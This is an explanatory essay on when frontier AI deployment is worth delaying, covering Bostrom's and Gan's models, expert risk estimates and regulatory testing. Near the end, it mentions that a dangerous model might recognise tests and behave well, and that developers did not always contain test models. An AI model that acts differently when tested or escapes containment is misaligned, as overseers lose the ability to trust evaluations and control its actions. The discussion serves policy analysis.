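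The objection also applies to his models that allow waiting, though the numbers are lower. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date comes when it is still 32 percent. He has replied that the 97 percent figure shows only the condition under which life expectancy would rise, not what risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed, and that the lottery would leave people's lives far more unequal. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't make the gamble acceptable.

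The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that people want more than years of well-being. In *Full speed ahead!*, he predicts that most people would refuse to risk everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000, even at odds far better than Bostrom's. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents. This argument doesn't account for people who simply want humanity to continue.

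Counting future people makes delay easier to justify. Suppose they matter nine times as much in total as the people now alive, and that they lose nothing from a month's delay. A catastrophe would then destroy ten times as much value, so the month would need to lower the risk by only 0.006 × (1 − *P*) points. Bostrom has written elsewhere about the value of future generations, and says he chose the narrower view here to see what follows from it. He has also pointed out that governments spend little on people who will live centuries from now, but they could still care whether such people exist.

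Some utilitarians, who want to maximise well-being whoever has it, think the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for our own species. AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. If the members of that civilisation could be as happy as people, the long-term future would not be lost, and the main victims would be the people alive at the time. Those people might reasonably want AI sooner because it could improve their health.

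Others reply that AI may not be conscious, or may care about nothing that people value. They also see nothing wrong with preferring a human future. A utilitarian who is unsure how much AI successors would be worth can still give future generations some weight. In the example above, if AI successors had an even chance of being worth as much as future people and otherwise were worth nothing, the expected loss from a catastrophe would still be 5.5 times the value of the lives of people now alive. The required reduction in risk would be 0.011 × (1 − *P*) points a month. The argument therefore weakens the case for long delays, but only someone who is sure that AI successors would be just as good can leave future generations out of the calculation.

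### What customers lose when development slows

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what customers would give up for a safer path. It assumes the same 18-month period and 75 percent chance of catastrophe as Gan's racing model. The regulator promises that three leading companies together will create a danger of no more than about 5 percent a month, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, because a foreign rival could catch up by then.

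One way to keep both promises is to stop training stronger models for a year and put all computing power into safety research. The companies then follow their original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so they need only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. But customers get no service until the 30 months are over and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

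The result depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a month of research at its usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. The plan works if research is at least 69 percent as productive as in that scenario. If the scenario is right, 7.5 months of full-time safety research would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

No plan could keep both promises if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all computing power spent on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in the scenario, for a total of about 17 months. At 57 percent of the assumed productivity, the same research would take the full 30 months and leave no computing power for development.

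Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of safety reviews, which Gan treats as a 12-month pause, could reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The customer losses cover only the AI services and leave out the wider benefits that customers pass on, such as a patient's longer life. Gan also doesn't put a price on the catastrophe. Someone who thinks the full-speed risk is 5 percent would expect the plan to lower it by at most five percentage points, and might not consider that worth losing 13 percent of the services.

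Gan's results also cast some doubt on the advice to pause late. In the scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving research computing power into safety reduces the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Starting later is no better, even if the productivity of safety research triples as models improve. Starting substantially later helps only if early findings also lose half their value over time, in which case the best time to start is after about nine months.

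Bostrom and Gan differ partly in what they count as dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the main danger comes only at launch, so a finished system can wait safely while researchers study it. In Gan's model, companies keep running their current system during a pause. By about month 16, that system is so dangerous that pausing with safety research at its usual level would add more risk than it removed. A late pause therefore makes most sense if developers can contain the finished system, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not always manage with their test models in 2026.

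### How far the experts disagree

Growiec and Prettner list nine estimates of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster, taken from a collection kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. The last column applies the monthly test, counting only deaths during the delay:

| Source of estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Danger a month's delay must remove |
|---|---|---|
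| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | Above 95% | 0.003% |
| Dan Hendrycks, AI safety researcher | Above 80% | 0.02% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70% | 0.03% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 50% | 0.06% |
| Yoshua Bengio, pioneer of neural networks | 20% | 0.24% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10–20% | 0.2–0.5% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records | 0.38% | 16% |
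| Yann LeCun, pioneer of neural networks | Below 0.01% | More than all of it |

On this test, everyone in the table from Musk upwards should want to wait if a month's work removes 1 percent of the danger. A superforecaster should want to wait only if the work reduces the danger remarkably fast, and for LeCun no delay could be worthwhile. Other estimates lie in between. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, and about three percentage points of that came from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction from AI by then at about 10 percent.

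Using the middle of each range, the nine estimates average about 39 percent, and their median is 20 percent. The three highest account for 70 percent of the total. A low estimate can't pull the average down by much, because no probability is below zero. The average would fall by five percentage points if Yudkowsky lowered his estimate from 95 to 50 percent, but by only about a thousandth of a point if LeCun made his a hundred times smaller.

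Someone who thinks each of the nine is equally likely to be right should still use the average, because a larger chance of disaster contributes more expected harm. But the nine are prominent people, not a random sample of those who understand AI, and their estimates cover different periods and outcomes. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives 17 percent, but a single very confident sceptic can greatly affect that figure. If LeCun's estimate were a hundred times smaller, it would drop to 11 percent.

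How long to wait also depends on how much a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe, which an average of experts' risk estimates doesn't show. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 80 percent and thinks a month's work removes 0.1 percent of it, or 0.08 percentage points. Another puts it at 2 percent and thinks a month's work removes 5 percent of it, or 0.1 points. Someone who trusts them equally should expect a reduction of 0.09 points. Averaging the two risks, averaging the two fractions removed, and multiplying the results gives more than one point, over ten times too much. Experts who publish a chance of catastrophe would help more if they also estimated how much a delay would lower it.

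### Making rules when people disagree

A tax on the harm AI causes fails, as liability does, when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A tax on expected harm avoids that problem, but Guerreiro and colleagues consider it impractical when people disagree about the danger, because the regulator cannot see what each developer believes.

A developer that already fears catastrophic harm needs less pressure from the rules to be careful, so one that is optimistic about the risk can gain by pretending to be worried. Public warnings from AI companies are therefore weak evidence of what the companies believe, at least where the rules reward them for sounding worried.

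Competition could make deployment too slow even if every company wanted to hurry. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a model by Callander and Li in which the regulator relies on companies to tell it what a new technology will do. An established company shares some of the regulator's caution because both benefit from the status quo. A newcomer has nothing to lose, so it pushes for approval even when the technology is bad for society. With more competition, the regulator gets less reliable information and approves fewer good products.

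Required tests followed by approval, which Guerreiro and colleagues prefer, don't depend on what developers say they believe. Tests can also reduce the disagreement itself. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose it is either very dangerous, with a 50 percent chance, or fairly safe, with a 1 percent chance. A pessimist is 90 percent sure that it is dangerous, and an optimist is 90 percent sure that it is safe:

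| | Pessimist's estimate of the risk | Optimist's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 45% | 5.9% |
| After three passes | 27% | 1.7% |
| After ten passes | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Ten passes would nearly end the argument, but only if both sides accepted that the tests were this informative. A pessimist may believe that a dangerous model would recognise a test and behave well, in which case a pass would be weak evidence of safety. Developers and their critics would then do better to agree beforehand which results should change their minds, and to use some of the delay to design tests both sides trust.

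### When the present pace is too slow or too fast

No single estimate of catastrophe decides whether present deployment is too cautious. The judgement also depends on what a delay would achieve and who would lose by it:

| Assumption | Points to deployment that is too slow | Points to deployment that is too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Far below 1% | Several percent or more |
| Effect of a month's delay | Developers waste the time, or less careful rivals catch up | Researchers remove a substantial part of the danger |
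| Lives at stake in the delay | The new model would soon prevent many deaths | Existing models can do most of the good, or trials would delay the benefits anyway |
| Value of extra wealth | It stays high as people get richer | It falls quickly |
| Future generations | They count for little, or AI successors would be just as good | They count for a lot, and AI could not replace them |
| Mistakes | The developer can withdraw the system in time | Nobody can undo the damage |

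Someone can hold beliefs from both columns. Eliminating a one-in-a-million chance that a hospital tool causes a catastrophe would lower the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points, far less than the 0.06 needed to justify a month's delay. The case for delaying that tool would have to rest on ordinary harm, such as missed tumours.

If a frontier model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a month's delay that removed 1 percent of that risk would lower it by 0.05 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.057 needed to justify waiting. If the delay removed 2 percent of the risk, it would clearly be worthwhile. A developer in Gan's racing model would still refuse to wait, because it would require a far larger reduction in risk before giving its rivals a month's lead.
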